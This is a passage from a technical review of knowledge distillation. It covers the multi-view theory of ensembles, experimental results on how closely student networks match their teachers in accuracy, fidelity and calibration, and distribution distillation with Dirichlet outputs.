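Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this account for a very large number of classes, k. Each class has two views, and each view is a vector at right angles to all the others. An input consists of k² patches, a few of which contain views while the rest contain only noise. A fraction μ of the inputs are single-view, and all labels are correct. The network has two layers and applies the same filters to every patch, with an activation function that suppresses weak signals. Gradient descent trains it from random initial weights, and the ensemble averages its networks' logits. With high probability, all the networks in the table reach perfect training accuracy, but their errors on new data differ.

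| | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| Single network | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Self-distilled network | at most 0.26μ |

A single network gets about half of the single-view inputs wrong, those that show only the view it did not learn. The number of members the ensemble needs grows only as a power of log k.

Self-distillation uses a teacher with the same architecture as the student. In the theorem, a network F is first trained on the labels and then trained to match a network G that started from a different random initialization. F keeps its own views and adds those of G, which makes the procedure an implicit ensemble of two. In about half of the classes, F and G had learned the same view, so F still lacks the other. Half of the single-view inputs in those classes show only the missing view. The error is therefore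 ½ × ½ × μ = 0.25μ. This result also assumes that the two views of a class are about equally strong.

All four bounds concern how often the top label is correct on new inputs from the training distribution. They do not cover calibration or inputs whose views were absent from training. In the theory, ensemble members disagree on single-view inputs because only some of them have learned the visible view. Distillation improves accuracy by removing these differences, so students that have learned every view would agree on those inputs. Distilling the ensemble several times and running all the students would therefore not recover the original disagreement.

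### Ten networks on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran experiments with residual networks (ResNets), a standard design for image classifiers. The table below shows test accuracies on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs for single networks and students. The first number in each network's name is the number of layers, and the second is how many times wider the network is than the basic design. The last column shows the share of the ensemble's gain that the student retains.

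| | Single | Ensemble of ten | Student | Self-distilled | Ensemble of ten students | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.57% | 73.14% | 75.60% | 37% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 78.94% | 78.12% | 80.35% | 54% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.43% | 79.07% | 81.56% | 54% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.51% | 82.25% | 83.36% | 79% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 83.54% | 83.26% | 84.27% | 75% |
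| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.75% | 83.56% | 84.87% | 70% |

Distillation helps every network, but the students keep only 37% to 79% of the ensemble's gain, while the student in the theorem keeps nearly all of it. The wide networks keep more, which may be because they have more capacity, since the theorem's student has room for every view. The pattern on CIFAR-10 is similar, with smaller gaps. A single ResNet-28-10 reaches 96.70% accuracy, the ensemble 97.20% and the student 97.06%.

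The ensemble of students tests whether the students have already absorbed all the views. It is never more than 0.2 points better than the original ensemble, which Allen-Zhu and Li take as a sign that each student has learned most of the ensemble's features. But if each student had learned them all, combining ten students should add nothing to one of them, and here it adds between 0.7 and 2.1 points. For ResNet-34-2 that is almost half of what combining ten ordinary networks adds. The students evidently still differ from one another in useful ways. (Other researchers measured directly how far CIFAR-100 students depart from their teachers.)

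Under the theory, the self-distilled networks should get about half of the improvement that the ensemble's students get, but they get 68% to 92% of it. Replacing one teacher with ten therefore added only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Freitag and colleagues similarly found that a single teacher gave most of the benefit in translation. The theory could fit these results if networks usually miss fewer than half of the views. If each network misses a given view with probability p, two together miss it with probability p², so the second removes a share 1 − p of the errors, or 80% if p = 0.2.

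Another experiment supports the idea that members must train separately. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the outputs of ten ResNet-28-2 networks and trained the sum as one large network. It reached 73.18% accuracy, less than a single ResNet-28-2. Wider networks trained this way gained at most half a point over a single network and remained far below the ensemble. This would be expected if learning stops once an image is classified correctly by a safe margin, because nothing would then push any part of the sum to learn a second view.

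### Models with fixed features

The explanation requires a student that can learn new features. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran the same comparison on models that cannot. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation treats a network's output as a linear function of how far each weight has moved from its random starting value. If training changes weight j by $\Delta_j$, the output becomes

$$f_{\text{trained}}(x)\approx f_{\text{start}}(x)+\sum_j \Delta_j\,\phi_j(x)$$

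where $\phi_j(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight j at the random start. These derivatives are a long list of features of the input x, which the random start fixes permanently. Training only sets the coefficients $\Delta_j$.

For the NTK version of a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the best of ten single models reached 69.15% accuracy and the ensemble 73.29%, but the distilled student reached only 68.82%. Across nine models with fixed random features, ensembling added between 3 and 6.4 points, while the student beat the best single model in only two cases, by at most 0.6 points. The best single model is a slightly harsher comparison than an average one, but the contrast with real networks is clear. Training the sum of the models directly also had the opposite effect from the one seen in real networks, reaching 74.71% in the ten-layer case, more than the ensemble.

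An ensemble of ten fixed-feature models combines ten different sets of features. A student of the same kind has only its own set, so it cannot represent functions that depend on the others. An ensemble of real networks also combines features, but a single network can learn those features if it needs them to fit its training targets.

For self-distillation the contrast is less clear than it looked in 2020. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, study a linear model on fixed features with a penalty λ on large coefficients. The student has the same features, data and penalty as its teacher, and trains on a mixture of the labels (weight 1 − ξ) and the teacher's predictions (weight ξ). Its expected squared error on new data is

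$$R_{\text{student}}(\xi)=R-2\xi\,(R-C)+\xi^2D$$

Here R is the teacher's error, C is the average product of the teacher's error and the error of a student trained only on the teacher's predictions, and D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. At ξ = 0 the student is identical to the teacher. Unless R equals C, the error curve has a nonzero slope there, so some other ξ gives a lower error. The best choice, ξ = (R − C)/D, lowers the error by (R − C)²/D. Dang and colleagues prove that the error strictly falls at every λ where slightly changing the penalty would change the teacher's error.

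Copying the teacher's predictions shrinks the coefficients a second time, which helps if the penalty was too weak. If the penalty was too strong, the best ξ is negative, and the student moves away from the teacher's predictions. Self-distillation can therefore help without any feature learning, by correcting the regularization alone, and some of the NTK failures may come from an unsuitable mixture rather than fixed features. But the result concerns a single teacher that uses the same features as the student, so it does not explain how a student could learn an ensemble's pooled features.

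### Do real images have this structure?

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for direct evidence of views by mapping which parts of a photograph ten ResNet-34s used to recognize a car. The parts differed between networks. They also trained new networks on the internal channels of a fixed, pretrained network. With all 64 channels, single ResNet-28-4 networks reached 79.10% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and their ensemble reached 82.64%. With an eighth of the channels, the single networks fell to 76.88%, but the ensemble fell only to 82.24%. Images clearly contain redundant clues, as the theory requires, but whether training stops after finding some of them is a separate question.

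Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, counted features across 20 ResNet-18s, each trained on a random 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. They took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last layer, grouped the ones that correlated strongly across networks into 680 features, and recorded which features each test image contained. The ensemble was most confident on images with few features, which is the reverse of the multi-view theory, where images with more views of their class are easier. The images with few features tended to be typical examples, while those with many showed unusual objects or angles.

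They suggest instead that easy images contain a few common features, which nearly every network learns, and hard images contain many rare ones, which only some networks learn. Members of the ensemble would still learn different features, but they would differ mainly in the rare features of hard images. Their count does not clearly refute the multi-view account, because one direction in the last layer could respond to wheels, windows and headlights together and be counted as a single feature.

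In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested another consequence. If a student adds its own views to its teacher's, a student of that student should have still more views. They ran three rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, with and without heavy data augmentation, and with three different weights on the true labels. The first round improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 setups, but the second reduced it in nine. A ResNet-18 without augmentation, for example, went from 95.57% to 95.84%, then to 95.60% and 95.59%. Only two setups improved in every round.

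This counts against the theory, though less decisively than Pham and colleagues suggest. With two views per class, each round should halve the number of missing views, so a first gain of 0.27 points should be followed by a second of about 0.13. The standard deviation between runs was often that large, and each figure averages only three runs. But repeated declines are still hard to explain if students accumulate views.

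The same team found that students improved as the ensemble teaching them grew from two networks to nine, as the theory predicts, but never matched the ensemble's performance. They also found that born-again networks, which average the original network with its successive students, performed worse than ordinary ensembles. This fits the multi-view account well, since students that inherit their teacher's views have less to add when averaged with it.

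Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation works by finding flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Their results make this doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student reached a flatter minimum than a network trained with a method designed to find flat minima, but without augmentation that network was more accurate (96.25%). On a dataset of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), even though its minimum was sharper on both of their measures.

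*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of training data. A student trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set reached 35.4% accuracy with ordinary labels. Label smoothing added 0.4 points, and soft targets from a teacher trained on the full set added 25.5. Internal features also resembled the teacher's more closely in distilled students than in students trained on labels. Both findings favor explanations in which students learn features from soft targets, but they don't specifically support the multi-view account, since a teacher trained on ten times as much data has learned many other things it could transfer.

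### Self-distilled language models

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured loss on held-out text as NLL per token. A single model had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real text and text generated by the ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, so it retained about 83% of the ensemble's improvement over a single model.

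When a single model generated the text instead, the student's loss was about 3.43. If self-distillation implicitly ensembles two models, the student should perform about as well as a real ensemble of two. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit of 3.34 shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of models, which puts an ensemble of two near 3.46. The student did slightly better than that, though the estimate is rough.

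A stricter test is to build ensembles out of self-distilled models. If self-distillation has the same effect as adding a second member, it should make no difference once an ensemble is very large. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, extrapolated the loss to infinitely many members and got 3.32 with self-distilled models and 3.31 with ordinary ones. Adding a stronger model's paraphrases of the training text lowered the limit by at least 0.12, so the lack of effect is specific to self-distillation.

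Kim and colleagues interpret this as support for the claim that self-distillation implicitly ensembles two models, and it is the best recent evidence for that part of the theory. But it does not show that the models learned different views. Averaging lowers NLL whenever models vary from run to run, whatever the cause, and any form of self-distillation that reduced this variation would also become redundant in a large ensemble.

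## CIFAR-100 students that do not match their teachers

A student can gain much of an ensemble's accuracy and still make different predictions on many inputs. Stanton and colleagues measured how often this happens on CIFAR-100. Their teachers were ensembles of up to 12 ResNet-56s, each trained on the true labels for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The student was a single ResNet-56, trained for 300 epochs to match the ensemble's averaged prediction. Its loss did not use the true labels, so a competing objective could not explain a failure to match the teacher.

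The first test of the procedure used an easy task. A small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits classified about 85% of test digits correctly. A second network with the same architecture was trained on the first network's outputs for a much larger set of handwritten characters. The two networks then agreed on more than 99% of test images, so the second had copied most of the first's mistakes too.

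Students matched their teachers much less closely on CIFAR-100. Teacher and student chose the same label for 84.5% of test images with a five-member teacher, a temperature of 4 and the usual random crops and flips. The best of the other training setups reached 86%.

### Students of a different teacher

Even the 86% overstates how much the student copied, since accurate networks agree on many images anyway. In a control experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student on the outputs of a different, independently trained teacher. This student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Most of the agreement therefore reflects what all good CIFAR-100 classifiers share.

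This control is easier to interpret for a single teacher than for a large ensemble. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each member, so two large ensembles of the same design make similar predictions, and a student learns almost the same thing from either. The two students can therefore differ only slightly even when distillation has transferred what all such ensembles share, which is what most users want. But the disagreement on one image in seven doesn't depend on the control and needs a separate explanation.

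### Capacity, architecture and data

Limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason a single student fails to match an ensemble of five networks. Students also failed to match a single teacher of their own architecture, whose function they could certainly represent. When Stanton and colleagues doubled the depth of the student, agreement rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. These results don't rule out a capacity limit for ensembles, since nobody has found weights with which one ResNet-56 reproduces the average of five.

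Capacity matters when the student is much smaller than its teacher. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that small students could not mimic large teachers, and that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, measured this limit for the task of recognizing which sprays of particles in a collider came from a top quark. Distillation brought students with 16,000 parameters clearly closer to their 2.1-million-parameter teacher, but a student with 1,200 was no closer to the teacher, and no more accurate, than the same network trained on labels. A student of another design still gained a little from distillation with 1,800 parameters.

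Agreement is also low beyond ResNets and small photographs. With VGG-16, an older network design, agreement on CIFAR-100 stayed below 85%. Stanton and colleagues also distilled ImageNet classifiers and networks that classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. Each student had the same architecture as the networks in its teacher ensemble.

| | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL from teacher to student |
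|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: one teacher | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet: three | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | 0.157 |
| ImageNet: five | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| IMDB: one teacher | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB: three | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.064 |
| IMDB: five | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |

With five teachers, the student's retained share in accuracy is about 42% on ImageNet and 63% on IMDB. With a single teacher, it is already 26% and 35%.

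Larger ensembles are easier to copy. On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with its teacher kept rising as the ensemble grew to 12 members, though the student's accuracy hardly improved beyond four. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths the scores of unlikely classes, which makes them easier to match.

The student may not have seen enough inputs to determine the teacher's function. To test this, Stanton and colleagues added rotated, flipped and recolored images, images from a generative model, and blends of two photographs (mixup), and used the teacher's output on each added image as the target. Mixup at a temperature of 4 produced the 86%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made the student worse on every measure. Temperature had a larger effect than most of these changes. For five ResNet-20s and a reduced training set, raising it from 1 to 4 increased agreement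 from 67.2% to 74.8%.

Students may also fail to match their teachers because they usually train on the same images. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained ensembles on one half. Students that learned from the ensemble's outputs on the unseen half agreed with it more and were better calibrated than students that learned from its outputs on the half it had trained on. They were also less accurate, probably because the ensemble is almost always correct on its own training images but makes errors on new ones, which the student has to copy. Using both halves combined the advantages, but agreement still reached only about 85%.

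### Training that misses a known solution

Students often fail to match the teacher even on the images they train on. With 50,000 synthetic images in the transfer set, a self-distilled ResNet-56 agreed with its teacher on 95% of its training inputs. With rotations, vertical flips or color changes, training agreement fell to between 80% and 90%, and with all three together it fell to 60% in self-distillation. Yet combining all three gave better agreement on test images than several milder treatments under which students matched the teacher more closely in training. More varied inputs give the student more information about the teacher's function but make the teacher harder to match.

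Stanton and colleagues isolated this problem by training one ResNet-20 to copy another. They replaced the network's usual normalization layers, which can make two networks with identical weights give different outputs. After 300 epochs, the student's predictions matched its teacher's on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs, they matched on 83.3%. The last 4,000 epochs added about 2 points, so at that pace a perfect match would take more than 30,000 further epochs. The longer runs also dropped a penalty on large weights, which may account for some of the improvement. The student did worse when trained with Adam, another common optimization method.

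In this setup a perfect solution certainly exists, namely the teacher's own weights. Stanton and colleagues started the student part of the way toward them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With λ at 0.25 or below, training ended at a different solution that had a higher loss and disagreed considerably with the teacher. At λ = 0.375 the outcome changed abruptly, and the loss fell to its optimal value while agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not help, as test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from an unrelated random start.

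The main obstacle in this experiment is therefore optimization. The student can represent the teacher's function, and training reaches it when the student's initial weights are close to the teacher's, but not from an ordinary random initialization. Starting near the teacher isn't a practical fix, because anyone who already has the teacher's final weights in the student's architecture has no need to train a student. When the teacher is an ensemble, no such weights exist.

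### When disagreement helps

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy, so a self-distilled student can beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it. As Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the transfer set, self-distilled ResNet-56s agreed more with their teachers but became less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement also increased, and accuracy rose slightly.

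IMDB reviews have only two labels, so whenever teacher and student disagree, exactly one of them is right. This makes it possible to count the helpful and harmful disagreements. With a single teacher, they disagreed on 13.5% of reviews and the student was 1.0 point more accurate, so it must have corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of reviews and made a new mistake on 6.3%. With five teachers, disagreement was rarer, but the student made a new mistake on 5.1% of reviews and corrected the ensemble on only 4.1%.

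*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) gives an identity that separates these effects for networks with numerical outputs. If f is the true value, t the teacher's output and s the student's, then for squared error

$$\mathbb E(f-s)^2=\mathbb E(f-t)^2+\mathbb E(t-s)^2+2\,\mathbb E(f-t)(t-s)$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's error, and the second measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The third is negative if the student tends to differ from the teacher in the direction of the truth. The student has a lower error than its teacher when the third term is negative and larger in magnitude than the second.

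A student that departs from a single teacher can plausibly improve on it, because some of the teacher's errors come from its random initialization, and a student initialized differently need not repeat them. Under the multi-view account, the student may also learn views that the teacher missed. An ensemble has already averaged out most errors of this kind, so a student that departs from it mainly adds new errors.

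The same reasoning explains why agreement and the benefit of self-distillation rose together in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, a result that seems to contradict Stanton and colleagues. In most of those experiments, the student trained on only a fraction of the teacher's data. The teacher, like an ensemble, was therefore much better than a network trained on the student's labels alone, so copying it closely helped the student.

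In self-distillation, adding true labels to the loss made the student more accurate without improving its agreement with the teacher. With an ensemble as the teacher, Stanton and colleagues found a slight benefit when the labels had a weight of 0.1, but higher weights mostly reduced both accuracy and agreement.

### Fidelity and calibration

In ensemble distillation, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. This makes sense because a student that reproduces the ensemble's probabilities also reproduces its calibration, but it depends on the ensemble being well calibrated. Students trained with mixup at a temperature of 1 had the best NLL, better even than their ensembles, although a temperature of 4 gave higher fidelity.

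Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, measured how much of a teacher's calibration carries over to the student. They trained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. They improved its calibration with an ensemble of two, with temperature scaling, or with both. Temperature scaling divides a trained model's logits by a temperature learned from held-out data, usually to reduce overconfidence. The table gives the average ECE on datasets of the same kind as the training data but from a different source.

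| | ECE |
|---|---|
| Single model | 0.193 |
| Ensemble of two | 0.166 |
| Single model with temperature scaling | 0.164 |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling | 0.154 |
| Student of the ensemble | 0.199 |
| Student of the scaled single model | 0.174 |
| Student of the scaled ensemble | 0.172 |
| The same, softening only the teacher | 0.155 |

The student distilled from the plain ensemble kept none of its advantage in ECE and scored slightly worse than an ordinary model. The benefit of temperature scaling transferred much better. To separate the two contributions, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal compared teachers with and without each component, and then compared their students. The median share of the improvement that reached the student, across several calibration measures, was 40.8% for ensembling and 111.2% for temperature scaling. This may be because temperature scaling mostly lowers confidence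 everywhere, which is easy to copy, while the ensemble's corrections vary from input to input. An ensemble of two also gives the student less to copy than the larger ensembles on CIFAR-100.

The last row uses a different distillation loss. Normally the same temperature divides the teacher's and the student's logits, so the student matches the teacher's softened probabilities only after softening its own. Here, a temperature chosen for good calibration divides only the teacher's logits, and the student learns to output the resulting probabilities directly. This raises the retained share in ECE, relative to the scaled ensemble, from 54% to 97%, so the choice of loss can evidently matter as much as the quality of the teacher's probabilities.

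A result from language models also links fidelity to useful uncertainty. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to predict how widely a model's sampled answers would vary. The students were better at detecting false answers where their entropy followed the teacher's variation more closely across questions.

### Thousands of epochs

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, argued that most researchers stop distillation far too early and give the student poor targets. A common shortcut is to compute the teacher's output once per image and reuse it while training the student on different random crops. If a crop cuts out the main object, the stored target no longer matches it. Beyer and colleagues instead ran the teacher on the same crop as the student and, in their best setup, on the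 same mixup blends. The teacher was a large ResNet-152 with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and the student was a ResNet-50 that needs about a tenth of the computation.

| Student's accuracy after | 300 epochs | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, no teacher | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | not run |
| Stored teacher outputs | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
| Same crop for both | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
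| Same crop and mixup | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

Measured against the best label-trained student, the retained share rises from 44% after 300 epochs to 86% after 9,600. A student trained on stored teacher outputs never did better than the best label-trained one, however long it trained. On a dataset of just 1,020 flower photographs, the student's accuracy rose from 77.5% after 1,000 epochs to 96.9% after a million, close to the teacher's 97.8%.

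Beyer and colleagues also tried a small ensemble that averaged the logits of the teacher above and a version of it adapted to higher-resolution images. The ensemble's student reached 82.82%, only 0.18 points more than the 82.64% reached by a student of the higher-resolution model alone. However, the two members came from the same pretrained network and probably differed less than separately trained ones would.

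These results show that long training closes most of the accuracy gap, but not that the student's predictions match the teacher's. Beyer and colleagues describe their method as matching functions, yet they report only accuracy. On photographs of food, their student reached 87.20% and the teacher 86.24%, so the two must differ on at least 0.96% of images and may differ on many more. Stanton and colleagues also tried identical inputs, mixup and longer training. All of these improved the student's accuracy, but its predictions still differed greatly from the teacher's.

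Distilled models for computer code show similar gaps. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites tests that found behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher, which accuracy alone had not revealed. Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a distilled model should report which of the teacher's other properties, such as calibration, it has lost.

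Training the student for longer may also matter less for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distilling on a very large amount of text gave the same result as ordinary training on that text when the teacher was chosen optimally for the student's size, and a worse result with any other teacher.

### Copied mistakes

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared students of single teachers with two controls. The first started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained on labels, with the data in a different order. The second was a student whose targets gave every class the same probability, which amounts to label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 students disagreed with their teacher on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for the label-trained control.

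Distillation could do little more in that setup because the teacher's outputs were nearly the same as the labels. The teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with almost complete confidence, and the temperature was 1. With heavier augmentation, the teacher's training accuracy fell to 84%, and its outputs contained more information. Distillation then reduced disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. The uniform targets still produced the most accurate student (65.7%, against 64.4% for the best distilled one), even though it disagreed with the teacher on 24.0% of images, so fidelity to a single teacher is a different goal from accuracy.

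Mason-Williams and colleagues also report that higher temperatures made students less similar to their teachers, whereas Stanton and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may come from the loss function. Mason-Williams and colleagues train on true labels as well as the teacher's outputs and leave out the factor T², so a higher temperature weakens the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

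Their most worrying finding is that students copy the teacher's mistakes disproportionately. With heavier augmentation, distillation increased agreement by about 12 percentage points on images that the teacher got wrong, and by much less on images that it got right. But the same pattern would appear if the student simply moved closer to the teacher everywhere. Suppose a control network disagrees with the teacher on 9% of the images that the teacher gets right and 39% of those it gets wrong, which fits the overall figure of about 20%. If distillation removes 30% of the disagreements in each group, agreement rises by 2.7 points in the first and 11.7 in the second. The larger increase on the teacher's mistakes may therefore only reflect that there was more disagreement to remove, rather than that mistakes transfer more easily.

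In jet classification, students do inherit their teachers' specific mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues distilled six teachers into five students, and in all 30 combinations the student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same network did when trained on labels. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a background jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher did. Distillation also more than halved the average KL divergence between teacher and student, so much more of the agreement was specific to the teacher than on CIFAR-100.

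The students still gained overall, because distillation removed far more false alarms than it added. Students of an ensemble of three networks did better than students of just one of those networks. An ensemble's student can still inherit mistakes, because averaging keeps the errors that most of the networks share.

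## One network that predicts the spread of 100 networks

Distribution distillation is meant to keep the information about disagreement among an ensemble's members that a single probability vector loses. Malinin and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and tested it on ensembles of 100 networks. Their student network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution and trains on the members' separate predictions instead of their average.

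### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has a positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class. It gives a probability vector π the density

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$$

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and here it only scales the density so that it integrates to 1. The average vector has entries $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. The sum $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly the vectors cluster around this average. Multiplying every parameter by ten therefore shrinks the spread but leaves the average unchanged.

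All three uncertainty measures follow from the parameters without any sampling. Their definitions are the same as for an ensemble, with the Dirichlet's vectors in place of the members' predictions. Data uncertainty, for example, has a closed form:

$$-\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\bigl[\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr]$$

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The table shows three Dirichlet distributions over two classes, all with the average (0.5, 0.5).

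| Parameters | Standard deviation of each probability | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0.05 | 0.693 nats | 0.688 nats | 0.005 nats |
| (1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.693 nats | 0.500 nats | 0.193 nats |
| (0.65, 0.65) | 0.33 | 0.693 nats | 0.432 nats | 0.261 nats |

With parameters (50, 50), nearly all the vectors are close to an even split, as in ensemble A from the introduction, whose two members both predicted (0.5, 0.5). With (1, 1), every vector is equally likely. Parameters below 1 concentrate the density toward the two extremes, which is closer to ensemble B, whose members predicted (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

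The student needs no extra outputs. Like any classifier, it computes one logit $z_c$ per class, and it sets $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$. The mean of the Dirichlet is then exactly the softmax of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax, so an ordinary classifier does not use the overall level of its logits. In this student, that level determines $\alpha_0$. For example, raising both logits by about 4.3 changes the $\alpha$ values from (0.65, 0.65) to (50, 50). The drawback of adding no outputs is that the student has only one number per input to describe the spread.

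### The likelihood loss and the falling temperature

The student trains to make the members' predictions likely under its Dirichlet. For one input, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_c\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\,\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_c^{(m)}$$

where $\pi^{(m)}$ is the prediction of member m. The members enter the loss only through their average log-probability for each class. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the best student does with these averages:

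$$\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)=\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_c^{(m)}$$

For ensemble B, the solution is about (0.65, 0.65). Ensemble A has no finite solution because its members agree exactly, so the loss keeps falling as $\alpha_0$ grows and the student's mutual information tends to zero, as it should. Mean distillation gives A and B the same target, but this loss distinguishes them. For B, the fitted Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.26 nats, below the ensemble's 0.368, because it also puts some probability on vectors between the two members.

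The loss uses logarithms, so it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities and becomes infinite if the computer rounds one to zero. Malinin and colleagues avoided this by mixing 0.01% of a uniform distribution into every member's prediction.

Training the student on photographs also required a temperature. The members assign nearly all the probability to one class for most of their training images, so their predictions lie near the corners of the space of probability vectors. A newly initialized student puts its density near the center, where there are hardly any predictions. Dividing all logits in both the ensemble and the student by a temperature of 10 brings the predictions and the student's density closer together. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9999 becomes 0.715.

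High temperatures also shrink the disagreement that the student should learn, so the temperature has to come down during training. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at 10 for 30 epochs, fell steadily to 1 over the next 30, and stayed there for the last 30. Starting temperatures below 5 did not work well, and 20 was no better than 10.

### Three spirals

Malinin and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane, where they could plot the student's uncertainty everywhere. The points form three spiral arms, one per class, which get noisier farther from the center. The ensemble had 100 small networks trained on 3,000 points.

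A single network misclassified 13.21% of test points and the ensemble 12.37%. A mean-distilled student misclassified 12.39%, retaining 98% of the ensemble's improvement over the single network, and the distribution-distilled student misclassified 12.47%, retaining 88%. The two students differ by only two or three test points out of 3,000, but a slightly higher error for the distribution-distilled student would not be surprising, since it has to learn the spread as well as the average.

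Near the training data, the student separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, and data uncertainty was high where the noisy arms overlap. Farther from the training data, the ensemble members disagreed, but the student wrongly predicted low knowledge uncertainty in large areas.

As in mean distillation, a transfer set made of the ensemble's own training points contains few examples of strong disagreement. The fix was to sample a thick ring of new points around the spirals, run the ensemble on them, and add its predictions to the transfer set. The holes disappeared, and the error rose only to 12.50%.

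Auxiliary inputs can form a ring around two-dimensional data, but they can't surround the set of all natural photographs. For images, they have to be a sample of unfamiliar pictures, and the student has to generalize from that sample to other unfamiliar pictures.

### A hundred image classifiers

The ensemble for each of three datasets had 100 VGG-16 networks. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The retained shares are in parentheses.

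| | Single network | Ensemble | Mean distillation | Distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: error | 8.0% | 6.2% | 6.7% (72%) | 7.3% (39%) |
| CIFAR-100: error | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% (59%) | 27.9% (61%) |
| TinyImageNet: error | 41.8% | 36.6% | 38.3% (67%) | 37.6% (81%) |
| CIFAR-10: ECE | 2.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% (−44%) | 1.0% (133%) |
| CIFAR-100: ECE | 9.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% (14%) | 4.9% (54%) |
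| TinyImageNet: ECE | 18.3% | 3.8% | 14.8% (24%) | 7.2% (77%) |
| CIFAR-10: NLL | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 (50%) | 0.25 (0%) |
| CIFAR-100: NLL | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 (36%) | 1.14 (7%) |
| TinyImageNet: NLL | 2.15 | 1.51 | 1.77 (59%) | 1.83 (50%) |

Neither student is clearly more accurate. Distribution distillation kept much more of the ensemble's advantage in ECE and less of its advantage in NLL. The two scores can diverge because ECE evaluates only the confidence in the top label, while NLL depends on the probability of the correct label, even when the student ranks it low.

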